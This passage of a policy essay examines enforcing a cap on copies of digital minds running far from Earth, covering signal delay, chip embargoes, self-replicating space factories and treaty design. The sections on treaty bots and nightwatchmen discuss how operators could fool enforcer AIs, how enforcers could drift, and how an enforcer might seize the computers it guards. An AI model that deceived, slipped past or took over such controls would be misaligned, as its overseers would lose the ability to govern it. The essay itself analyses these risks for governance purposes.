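If an operator moves minds away from Earth to avoid a cap, the minds' replies take longer to reach customers. Minds on the Moon could still hold slow conversations with people. An answer from a mind near Jupiter would arrive more than an hour after the question was sent, so customers who wanted a companion or a live assistant would choose other providers.

Messages would still get through. *Space AI* (2025) describes delay-tolerant networks, in which each relay stores data until it can send the data on. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that such networks must avoid protocols that rely on many rounds of replies. A mind near Jupiter could therefore receive a request for a novel or a computer program and send back the finished work.

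The cost of waiting for payment is small inside the Solar System. Sandberg applies the economist Paul Krugman's theory of interstellar trade, in which goods in transit have to earn the same interest as goods at home. At 5% a year, the 66-minute wait for Jupiter adds about 0.0006% to the price. *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013) gives 8.5 years for a signal's round trip to Proxima Centauri, which would add 51%. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, the wait for Jupiter would add only about 0.15%, but nobody could afford to wait for Proxima Centauri.

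Fast minds would find the isolation harder to bear, but several comments on the LessWrong post point out that they could just sleep, slow down or wait. An operator could run other copies on the idle chips in the meantime, so the delay need not waste much hardware.

Signal delay therefore gives operators who need live contact with customers the strongest reason to stay near the Earth, where governments have the most power over them. It gives much less reason to operators who sell finished work, and almost none to those who only want the minds to exist.

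### Enforcers on the spot

Sandberg observes that an empire cannot hold a province that can raise an army before the emperor's troops arrive. Empires therefore gave power to local governors. A government could likewise put something next to the distant computer to act without waiting for Earth.

The simplest version is the renewal system that pauses a computer unless it receives a new code each month. A code takes only a few hours to reach Neptune, so the system would work anywhere in the Solar System. But it would react slowly, because a month lasts about 83 years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. It also could not detect whether the operator was obeying the cap.

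Financial markets have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far. A similar device could block any copy above the limit from starting. Sandberg warns that such rules work only if they measure the right thing. A limit on the number of copies would not stop a mind from running 500 times faster than before.

Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots would be more flexible than digital inspectors, which only report what they find. A treaty bot could pause the extra copies itself. Bostrom and Shulman think many of these bots would need at least human-level intelligence, since they could enforce terms that call for judgement. For example, a bot might have to decide whether two branching copies had grown different enough to count as separate minds. Developers could copy a bot exactly, so that every computer had an enforcer with the same commitments.

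It would make sense to install the bot before launch, because sending a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes at 100 megabits a second would take about three months. *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions the similar idea of sending other civilisations a whole language model, so that they could question it without waiting years for each reply.

A bot would also have to cope with minds that thought faster than it did. Running the bot at their speed could use as much hardware as the minds themselves. Letting it control the chips, so that no new copy could start without its permission, would need less hardware. The minds would then have to wait for the bot, however slowly it thought.

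### Trust and drift

A rival could hide a secret function in a treaty bot, just as it could in a digital inspector. Bostrom and Shulman expect governments to find it easier to build enforcers for their own use, because they can rely on developers they trust. It would therefore be easier for a country to limit the number of copies its own companies run than for two rivals to enforce a treaty.

Distance makes the problem worse because Earth would learn about a compromised bot only after the operator had time to exploit it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experimenters could use exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, and that an attack perfected on one copy would work on all the others. An operator who stole a copy of the bot could try thousands of lies on it and use the most successful one on every enforcer in the fleet.

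The bot might also become a threat, since its power to pause every mind on a computer could let it take the computer over. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly supervise any autonomous AI security force, which would be difficult if radio signals took hours to reach the supervisors.

Even an honest enforcer might change over time. Sandberg argues that a system can absorb only so much change before it loses its identity, and that faster thinking uses up this "change budget" sooner. Hanson expects emulated people to grow inflexible with age. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he estimates that their useful careers last perhaps a subjective century. A subjective century takes about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed and 53 minutes at a million times. At the higher speed, an enforcer near Jupiter could finish its career before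 receiving an answer to its first question.

Hanson's estimate concerns emulated brains. An AI system with fixed parameters would not age in this way, but it also would not learn from experience, and operators could keep using any trick that had worked once.

A government could regularly replace the enforcer with a fresh copy of the original, but that would erase everything the enforcer had learned about the operator along with the drift. To keep some of that knowledge, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto later changes. This check could run on the distant computer without a signal from Earth, as long as the operator could not tamper with the saved version.

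An enforcer that never changed would cause a different problem. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could make treaties permanent, but they advise against making too many permanent choices early, above all ones that destroy the will to reverse them. The enforcer would therefore need a way to accept new instructions from Earth, but anyone who stole the key used to authenticate those instructions could rewrite the law. Even with a secure key, an enforcer near Proxima Centauri would go on pausing extra copies for more than four years after Earth repealed its cap. Minds there running at 1,000 times human speed would live under the repealed law for over 4,000 subjective years.

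## Computing that no longer needs supplies from Earth

An enforcer that controls the chips can uphold a cap far from Earth as long as every chip comes from Earth. An operator who could make chips in space would leave the enforcer's controls out of them, but nobody can make chips there yet. Nobody can repair a satellite's failed chips either, so an operator has to keep buying replacements from factories, and launching them from sites, that governments can reach. This dependence works slowly, but it is probably the strongest control over orbital computing, because an operator can't escape it by encrypting data, registering its satellites in another country or ignoring orders.

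### How long a fleet would last without deliveries

Suppose governments stop all deliveries to an operator with 1,000 satellites like AI1, each running 500 copies. If a fraction f of the chips fails every year, the number of copies the fleet can run after t years is:

N = 500,000 × (1 − f)^t

At the 9% a year that Forethought assumes, half the chips would still work after about seven years.

| What the operator does | Start | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
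|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special, 17% fail each year | 500,000 | 197,000 | 78,000 | 12,000 |
| Nothing special, 9% fail each year | 500,000 | 312,000 | 195,000 | 76,000 |
| Runs at half power, 4.5% fail each year | 250,000 | 199,000 | 158,000 | 100,000 |
| Launches twice the chips, half of them switched off as spares | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 206,000 |

The third row assumes that running at half power halves the failure rate, which is a guess. Engineers often estimate that electronics wear out half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling, and AI1's radiator would be about 45 °C cooler at half power, but cooling would not protect the electronics from radiation. If the guess is right, the slower fleet would do more computing per year than the faster one after about 14 years, and both would do about the same amount over their lifetimes. An operator who wanted to keep minds running as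 long as possible might choose the slower fleet.

The spares cost more, and they need better panels. The cheap silicon panels in Forethought's model would supply only about 43% of their original power after ten years. The cells that engineers use on long missions lose about 0.18% of their power a year, but they cost $50 to $100 a watt. For a 250-kilowatt satellite, they would cost at least $12.5 million, compared with at most $125,000 for silicon.

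Satellites in low orbit also need working thrusters. Starlink's last about five years, and without thrust, a satellite below 600 kilometres falls back to Earth within a few years because of drag from the thin air. A higher satellite stays up much longer, but radiation there ruins its chips sooner. An operator who expected an embargo would do best to put the computers in orbit around the Sun, where there is no air to slow them down.

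An embargo would therefore take years to reduce the number of copies, but it would immediately stop the fleet from growing. Large fleets need deliveries even to stay the same size. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 of its million satellites every year. That would take between 3,400 and 14,000 launches a year, each carrying 100 tonnes, depending on which estimate of a satellite's weight is right.

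### The lightest part is the hardest to make

Panels, radiators, structure and coolant make up most of a satellite's mass. By a rough estimate, the bare silicon chips in the processors and memory of one AI1 rack weigh about a kilogram. A factory in space that could make everything else would need about a tonne of these chips from Earth for every thousand satellites.

Governments would find it hard to stop a tonne of cargo but easier to monitor who buys it. At Forethought's prices, the computing hardware for a thousand satellites costs about $3 billion. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chinese firms are trying to develop alternatives to both companies' products, so an embargo that China didn't join might not work for long.

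An operator could stockpile chips before an embargo, but the stockpile would not support growth for long. A stock that would last one factory a thousand years would last only about ten years if the number of factories doubled annually.

### What independence requires

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined a robot floating among spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks out the parts it needs, assembles a second robot, and copies the tape into it. The logic works, but the robot starts with finished parts, which a real factory would have to make from rock.

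Engineers say a system has "closure" when it can make everything it needs from what is around it. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. Energy closure is the easiest of the three where there is sunlight. Information would once have had to come from human supervisors on Earth, whom a government could order to stop work. Digital minds, including those whose number the cap is meant to limit, could do that job on site.

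Matter is the difficult one. The team measured it by how many kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram it builds. For one element, this extraction ratio R is:

R = O/(E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team set at 93%. Soil from the dark plains of the Moon is about 7% aluminium, so a machine that is 30% aluminium needs about 5 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. The same soil contains 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram.

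Panels, frames and radiators do well by this measure, because lunar soil is also about 20% silicon and 13% iron. The radiators would probably have to be aluminium, since Forethought's lightweight ones use carbon fibre and the soil has only about 100 parts per million of carbon. Robots are harder to make because they need motors, bearings and precise gears, though an operator could import the most difficult parts.

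Chips are the hardest thing to make without supplies from Earth. The NASA team set aside about 3 tonnes of machinery for making electronics, but one of ASML's most advanced machines weighs about 180 tonnes and performs only one of the hundreds of steps in making a processor. The process also needs extremely pure chemicals made from a large part of the periodic table.

An independent factory wouldn't need to make the best chips, however. Chips like those from twenty years ago are much easier to make. If they used a hundred times as much electricity for the same calculation, an industry that doubled in size every year could make up the difference with about seven more years of growth.

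### NASA's lunar factory

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how NASA came to study self-replicating factories. In 1979 a working group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tonnes of machinery. An ordinary factory of that size would need 6,000 years, but one that first built copies of itself would need less than 20. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, liked the idea, and the agency paid for a ten-week study the following summer.

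The team designed a "seed" factory of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would spend a year paving a disc 120 metres across and unpacking the factory under a roof of solar cells. Other robots would dig up soil, and the factory would separate it chemically, cast and cut the parts, and assemble them. The factory would use about 1.7 megawatts and produce its own weight in new equipment each working year. The team allowed two calendar years for every working year, presumably because the solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

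| Working years | Output if each factory builds its own copy | Output if all factories work on each copy together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 tonnes a year | 8,300 tonnes a year |
| 10 | 51,200 tonnes a year | 1.2 million tonnes a year |
| 18 | 13 million tonnes a year | 3.7 billion tonnes a year |

The team thought that all human industry produced about 4 billion tonnes a year. To reach about that much in 18 working years, it had to assume that a thousand factories could build a copy a thousand times as fast as one. More factories wouldn't speed up some steps, such as waiting for a casting to cool, so the middle column is more believable. Crowding might also slow growth. Two members of the summer study calculated that a flat factory could no longer expand once its own copies surrounded it, and that the total would then grow with the square of time rather than exponentially. The team replied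 that transport routes through the complex could keep the inner factories busy.

The design is weakest on closure, the share of its own needs that the factory can meet from local materials. A factory made of 18 common elements could reach full closure by processing 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while one that used the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984. All the versions passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so the last few per cent required 10 to 1,000 times as much digging. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% as "vitamins", such as microelectronics.

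Imports of that size would keep a growing industry dependent on Earth. Doubling a thousand factories that were 96% closed would take about 4,000 tonnes of imports, or 40 launches of 100 tonnes each. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a factory with only 80% closure, which would need five times as much imported mass, and notes that a fully closed factory would have to be heavier because it would need more kinds of machine.

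NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the work, and nobody has since built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials. Other engineers doubt that a single self-copying factory is the right goal. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) instead proposes a network of specialised plants on the Moon, similar to industry on Earth. People on Earth would send remote-controlled robots and complex electronics until the network could supply itself, which would take "just a few decades" according to the paper. A network would also give a regulator more warning than a single factory, since it would have to import electronics for years before it could make its own.

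### Taking Mercury apart

The most ambitious calculation comes from two Oxford researchers. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to know whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, and they needed a power supply. They proposed dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. They assumed that:

- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
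- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as useful power
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost
- turning rock into a working collector takes five years
- half of Mercury is suitable material

Each new collector helps lift the material for more. Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the swarm would double about every seven months. That is faster than the NASA factory, mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg treat energy as the only thing in short supply. They assume complete automation and don't calculate how many robots, smelters or chip factories the work would take.

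Heat is another problem. Lifting most of a planet in four years would take about 10²² watts, and by their assumptions processing and losses would take nine times as much. If all of that ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 13,000 °C, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. So the machines would have to do most of the processing in space, over a much larger area.

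This objection hardly affects the early stages. A swarm that collected as much sunlight as Earth receives would add less heat to Mercury than the Sun already does. At the average pace, the swarm would reach this size after about 14 years, and it would then be more than large enough to matter for a cap on digital minds.

Both numbers depend on the replicator. In 1980 Freitas designed a fusion-powered probe that would travel to another star and build copies of itself there from a seed of 433 tonnes. It would take 500 years to reproduce, largely because it would have to collect fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat a replicator of about that size as an upper limit and think 30 grams is reasonable, by comparison with acorns and bacteria, but nobody knows how to build a replicator of either size.

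### Growth on Earth and in space

Recent interest in the subject comes from economists and AI researchers thinking about factories on Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could also make the workers, an economy that reinvested everything could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

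Binder assumes no new technology. He also argues that a few jobs only humans can do would not stop growth at first. If one task in 20 needed people, workers from the other 19 could do it, and output could rise twentyfold before labour ran short. Growth would start slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

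The supply chain for robots could make the start slow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production now doubles about every three years. Output can't rise much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and exactly, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times today's output. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of the starting point, so reducer makers would have to expand at least twentyfold.

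His result also doesn't carry over directly to space, because American industry draws on thousands of suppliers, air, water and rich ores. Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would barely slow growth. But copper ore on Earth often contains about 0.6% copper, more than 400 times the concentration in lunar soil. A space industry could substitute aluminium for some of the copper or mine metal-rich asteroids, but each substitution means redesigning machines that nobody has yet run in a vacuum. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. They give even less evidence of how likely one is in space.

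### How much sunlight there is

If an independent industry did get going, it would have plenty of power. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The share that reaches a planet of radius r at a distance d is:

πr²/(4πd²)

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If a government enforced its cap everywhere out to the Moon's orbit, it would cover a disc 60 times as wide as the Earth, which still receives only about one part in 600,000. With panels and chips like AI1's, the sunlight that hits the Earth could power about 130 trillion copies that each needed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and all the Sun's light could power about 300 billion trillion.

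The power is not equally easy to collect everywhere.

| Distance from the Sun | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Panels for one AI1 (square metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 9,100 | 150 |
| Earth | 1,361 | 1,000 |
| Mars | 590 | 2,300 |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 220 | 6,200 |
| Jupiter | 50 | 27,000 |
| Neptune | 1.5 | 900,000 |

An operator who wanted to grow would move closer to the Sun. Solar panels near Mercury could be small, although they would run hot and lose some efficiency. An operator who wanted to be hard to reach would move farther out, for example to Jupiter. Computing there would need 27 times as much panel area as in Earth's orbit, or nuclear reactors. Either would add mass for every copy, so an industry there would probably take longer to double.

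### Outgrowing the regulator

Suppose a company from the country with a cap of 10,000 copies lands a fully independent 100-tonne factory on an asteroid. The factory could make 100 tonnes of equipment in its first year of production, or 20 satellites of 5 tonnes each. If its chips were as good as Earth's, those satellites could run 10,000 copies, so the factory could make enough satellites every year to fill the country's cap.

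A patient operator would build more factories first. The table shows how long the factories would take to reach two levels of output. The first is more than 16 satellites a day, the rate at which Soviet planners once hoped to shoot satellites down. The second is the output of all industry on Earth, assuming it starts at 4 billion tonnes a year and grows by 3% a year.

| Factories double every | Could build more than 16 satellites a day after | Match Earth's industry after |
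|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 years | 26 years |
| 2 years | 16 years | 55 years |
| 5 years | 41 years | 160 years |

The one-year and two-year rows fit Binder's estimates for Earth. The five-year row comes from a workshop held just before the NASA study. Participants imagined a "Hive" of machines in the asteroid belt that would start copying itself in 2040 and number 1,000 by 2080. Doubling every five years would give only 256 by then, so the workshop's figure implies somewhat faster growth.

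Errors in the starting sizes matter less than errors in the growth rates. If Earth's industry were twice as large, the factories would need only about one more doubling to catch up. But if it doubled as fast as the asteroid's, instead of growing by 3% a year as assumed, it would stay 40 million times larger. Binder makes the same point about rival countries, where a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. An independent industry would therefore overtake a regulator's economy only if that economy grew more slowly, perhaps because its government restricted automation.

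The growth would also be easy to underestimate. The asteroid industry would be only about a thousandth the size of Earth's ten doublings before it caught up. If it doubled every year, a government that waited until it looked important might have less than a decade left, although infrared telescopes could have detected it long before. Travel time wouldn't slow growth much until the industry spread to other stars. The NASA team calculated that factories spreading to fill a complete shell around the Sun would never have to move faster than about 100 metres a second, which spacecraft easily exceed.

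### Rules before and after independence

As long as an operator needs chips from Earth, a government can attach conditions to each delivery. It can demand reports, require chips that run only signed programs, and withhold the next shipment after a violation. Once the operator makes its own chips, the government can no longer enforce conditions this way and is left with trade, persuasion and force. Any agreement reached then would be between two industrial powers, and both would have to gain something from keeping it.

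Rules set before independence would survive only if they were built into the equipment or the operator still wanted to follow them. A signature lock in a chip from Earth would keep working, but locked chips would become a smaller share of the total. If the industry stopped buying from Earth and doubled every year by making computers without the lock, less than 0.1% of its computers would have the lock after ten years. To prevent this, the factories would also need a lock that kept them from making processors without one. The operator's engineers could probably remove the factory lock eventually, since they would need to understand the machines well enough to repair them.

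A safer rule would prevent full closure. The treaty would have to name the parts that only Earth may make, limit how many an operator may stockpile, and let inspectors look for chip-making equipment. The NASA team used the Tukey ratio, which is the mass a factory imports divided by the total mass it needs to copy itself, and aimed to bring it down to zero. Requiring a minimum ratio would be the wrong rule, because a factory could import tonnes of easily replaced steel and still make its own processors, or import only a few kilograms of processors and be wholly dependent on Earth.

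Such a rule would be easiest to agree on while importing supplies from Earth is cheaper than making them all in space, since operators would then give up little by accepting it. The last few per cent of supplies are expensive to make in space, and an operator with reliable deliveries may never think it worth the cost. But an operator that expects a government to cut off its supplies over every minor breach has a good reason to pay to make everything itself.

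## Whether the reasons for a cap hold for distant copies

Enforcing a cap on distant computers would be expensive and could bring a government into conflict with an industry that no longer needs its supplies, so the government would need a good reason to care how many copies run there. Distance weakens the reasons that concern elections and welfare budgets, but it strengthens the worry about lives that are not worth living. Power between societies also matters much more once copies can spread beyond Earth.

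### Elections, welfare and wages

Copies near Jupiter would have to vote in an election on Earth to swing it, and they could do so by radio, since a ballot would arrive within an hour. But a country can decide who is on its electoral roll without controlling the distant computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might give copies made by illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds, so that people have less to gain by making them.

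Much the same applies to welfare budgets. Copies that never claim a payment cost nothing, and a country could pay only its registered residents.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. If the argument is right, a copy near Jupiter that is about to lose power has a moral claim to energy even if it cannot apply for help.

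Distance does little to protect wages on Earth. A copy that sells finished work to customers there competes with local workers, and an hour's delay in delivery makes almost no difference for a novel or a computer program. A government worried about wages would have to control what its residents buy.

### Copies that come back

Suppose an operator runs a million copies near Jupiter for ten years and then sends them home as files. The stored copies don't count toward a cap on running copies until somebody on Earth starts them, and the police can then enforce the cap as they would against any other operator.

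But a million minds with ten years of memories would be waiting to run. Bostrom and Shulman compare starting an emulation of a person to that person waking from a coma, so refusing to start one might be like refusing to wake a patient. The imaginary country that allows 10,000 copies could let the million minds take turns, but even if it gave them every place under its cap, each would run for less than four days a year.

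### Lives not worth living

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* points out that if digital minds have no protection from the people who own their computers, anyone could copy a person and force the copy to work. On Earth, a colleague might report this or the police might search the building, but neither is likely near Jupiter. The essay also describes how the controller of a virtual world could reset it to an earlier state whenever something changed, such as who was in power. An operator could use the same method to undo a revolt before anyone outside heard of it.

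Consent would be a weak safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. They also think it would be wrong to create a mind that would probably suffer, even if it was glad to exist.

A cap limits how many lives can go wrong unseen, though it does not make anyone's life better. If one copy in a million were miserable, a society of 10,000 copies would probably contain no miserable copies. A population of 130 trillion, the number that the sunlight falling on the Earth could power, would contain 130 million. This argument is stronger when a government can see less, so it applies best to distant computers. But a cap would also prevent far more good lives than bad ones.

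People who care most about suffering disagree about what to do. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks settling space would probably increase total suffering, but he advises against opposing other people's plans to go and recommends working to make the future good if they do. Kovic (2021) argues from a similar starting point that people have a duty to make settlement as safe as possible through governance, but doubts that governments will act in time. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, thinks a catastrophe would mean that lives were, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been, and that having more people who sometimes suffer is not enough by itself.

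A government that wanted to forbid abuse directly, instead of capping the number of digital minds, would have to define abuse. According to a plan for governing space quoted in a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, working out exactly what counts as torture or slavery might require advanced AI.

### A society that outgrows the others

Bostrom and Shulman argue that because robots and digital minds can multiply as fast as materials and energy allow, unclaimed resources become much more valuable. Most unclaimed resources in the Solar System lie beyond Earth. A society with access to them could soon "dwarf" other societies and leave them powerless in a conflict.

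They think a race to grow may be more likely than an immediate attack, because an attacker would lose a lot while the two sides are still evenly matched. Once one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it can coerce the other with few losses, which makes coercion more tempting.

Suppose two societies start out equal, and one doubles its output every year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years the first is about 760 times as large. If it spent 1% of its output on weapons, its military budget would be more than seven times the other's whole economy.

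*How to make the future better* similarly argues that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by taking resources that nobody owns. Its example is a billionfold increase in energy, about the ratio between the Sun's output and the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Bostrom and Shulman therefore want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, to reduce the risk that countries will come into conflict over resources in space or develop AI unsafely in a rush to get them. The treaty forbids states to claim territory in space but is unclear about how much material a company may take. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they mine there.

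The argument has two weak points. If machines could multiply fast enough on Earth, one country might gain a decisive lead before expansion into space mattered. And a cap on copies would be a poor remedy, because a society with few minds and many automated factories could still become far more powerful than its neighbours. If the worry is power, a government should limit how much sunlight and material each society takes, though a country that limited only itself would make its own defeat more likely.

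### Whether distant settlements would fight

Bostrom and Shulman worry about one society becoming too strong, while other writers worry about having many independent ones. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres argues that scattered settlements would evolve into different species with different ideologies and come to distrust one another. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would mistake the weapons for preparations to attack, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma.

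On Earth, the usual remedy is a government strong enough to keep the peace, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres compares a government that spans the stars to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. A signal sent in 2018 would not reach the planet Gliese 581 d until 2038. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because a settlement with a huge number of neighbours might not know which of them had attacked it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the academic version of the argument, in which Torres calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable".

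The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Gottlieb lists his six dangers:

- Settlement would create new occasions for violent war.
- Technology for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at the Earth.
- Settlers might drop the rules that restrain dangerous technologies.
- Totalitarian rule would become more likely.
- Settlers would grow alien to one another, in body and in culture.
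- New technologies would bring dangers that nobody has foreseen.

The Space Review reports that Deudney wants no space settlement, or none for several centuries, and puts the threat from it in the same category as nuclear war. According to Perkovich (2022), he does favour an "Earth-centered" space programme that includes work on nuclear security.

Ćirković (2019) gives the fullest reply to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in an interstellar war, since an attacker would have to send an army and its supplies across light-years. The defenders could destroy whatever the attacker wanted to steal, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources without a fight. He also thinks aggression is a product of natural selection, which digital minds would leave behind. In support,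 he cites Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds copy themselves freely and do not compete for anything.

That last point is the least convincing. Minds that copy themselves faster than others will come to outnumber them, which is also a form of selection. Bostrom and Shulman expect that, without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the short run would override the values of existing governments and voters.

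In his post *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, the philosopher John Danaher doubts that isolation leads to war. Settlements that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. Gottlieb accepts that very different settlers might be dangerous, but points out that people will modify their bodies and minds on Earth as well. In *Book review* (2023), Bayesian Investor, a self-described adversary of Deudney, complains that Deudney gives little support for his claim that his own policies would work better.

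Both sides argue mostly about other stars, and their arguments are weaker within the Solar System. Torres's delays of decades shrink to hours there, and Ćirković calls delays of that length "rather trivial". But defenders would also lose much of the advantage he attributes to them, because an attacker could arrive within months or a few years. Planets are close enough together for both wars over resources and common rules, so a treaty would be most useful within the Solar System.

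### How far a government can reach

Gottlieb reports an estimate by the writer Kevin Kohler, based on the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can extend only as far as a message can travel in about three months and an army in about six. Mars is within these limits, and the nearest star is far outside them. A message would easily reach Jupiter in three months, but an army using current rockets would probably take more than six, since NASA's Juno probe took almost five years to get there.

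Kohler's limits are for people living at human speed. If they shrink in proportion as minds speed up, a message to minds running at 1,000 times human speed should take no more than about 2.2 hours, which puts the limit between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. At a million times human speed, the limit would be about six times the distance to the Moon. It is a guess that experience of empires carries over to digital minds, but on this reasoning fast minds would become ungovernable from Earth at much shorter distances than human-speed minds.

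Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) agrees with Torres that nobody can punish crimes across such distances, but proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent enforcer. This "nightwatchman" is named after Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property. It would always be stronger than the settlers, and would stop them from seizing other people's resources, building weapons that could destroy everyone, or creating suffering on a vast scale. No new probe could leave the settlement without a copy of it.

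Forethought gives the risk of vast suffering as one reason for a cap. Ćirković's reassurance about war rests on defence being easier than attack in space. If that is right, a cruel settlement could also be safe from everyone who wanted to stop it.

### The case against reaching out

Ćirković would object to the nightwatchman in principle. He thinks Torres's argument implies that diversity itself is the danger, which would also justify suppressing it on Earth. In his view, the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. He holds that freedoms are rights no authority "grants", and that losing the freedom to be different is comparable to dying, or worse.

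This is close to a right to leave. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and if digital minds were persons it would be hard to deny them the same right. But the right would belong to the mind, so an operator who transmits 10,000 copies to Jupiter without asking them is not exercising it. Leaving a country also doesn't normally free emigrants from every law, so the right would not obviously include a right to make a billion copies on arrival.

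The power to search every computer is dangerous even if its purpose is good. Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern any hardware that could run a mind, but they warn that better tools for coordination could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow. Deudney fears that settling space would lead to tyranny, while Ćirković fears that tyranny would result from preventing settlement.

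Forethought accepts much of this objection. It thinks nobody should trust a government with such power today, because surveillance built to catch terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers could not guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow code. All the nightwatchmen could also share the same fault. Building them differently would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one is flawed.

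The other objection is that a cap would prevent good lives. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, an extra good life is equally good near Jupiter and in London, so preventing it is an equal loss in either place.

Supporters of a strict person-affecting view see no loss, because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's reason: if a person had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Gottlieb prefers the view that extra good lives count for something, though perhaps less than improving existing ones. With enough lives, even a small value for each makes the loss huge.

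Bostrom and Shulman point to a possible compromise in which supporters of the total view accept strict limits near Earth in exchange for influence over distant galaxies. They could accept this because, on the total view, it doesn't matter where or when good lives happen. The compromise would give distant copies more freedom than nearby ones, whereas the worry about hidden abuse is a reason to give them less.

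### Policies and who would pay for them

| Policy | Reasons for a cap that it serves | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Mistreated copies, and later any society that others outgrow |
| Rules on return and trade | Elections, welfare, wages | Returning copies, customers on Earth, honest operators |
| A treaty on resources | Power | The countries and companies in the lead |
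| A ban on departure | All of them, for distant copies | Would-be settlers, minds never created, and everyone if disaster strikes the Earth |

Without a rule, people on Earth would save the cost of enforcement but face problems later. A few small settlements that cannot build their own chips might never cause such problems. The problems would be hardest to avoid if a settlement doubled every year.

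A country can enforce rules on return and trade within its own borders. Its government could limit how many returning copies may start, and could let operators sell to its residents only if they allowed inspections. The trade rule would help mistreated copies somewhat, since operators who want customers would have a reason to let inspectors in. It would do nothing for copies whose owner never trades. Buyers also can't easily tell where work was done, so honest operators would pay for inspections that dishonest ones avoided.

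A treaty on resources could give each society a share before anyone knows who will lead the race. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that every person should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. That fraction of the Sun's output alone would be about 380 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity use of the United States. Resources are plentiful enough for generous shares, so the leaders would give up dominance more than comfort. But digital minds created after the treaty would own only what somebody gave them.

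Such a treaty might be easier to agree on in parts, because rival countries might share safety standards long before they agreed on limits to growth. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) looks for lessons in the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, which coordinate services between countries that remain sovereign. It separates a "Survival Layer" of technical safety standards from an "Operational Layer" of economic and political rules, and suggests governing each differently.

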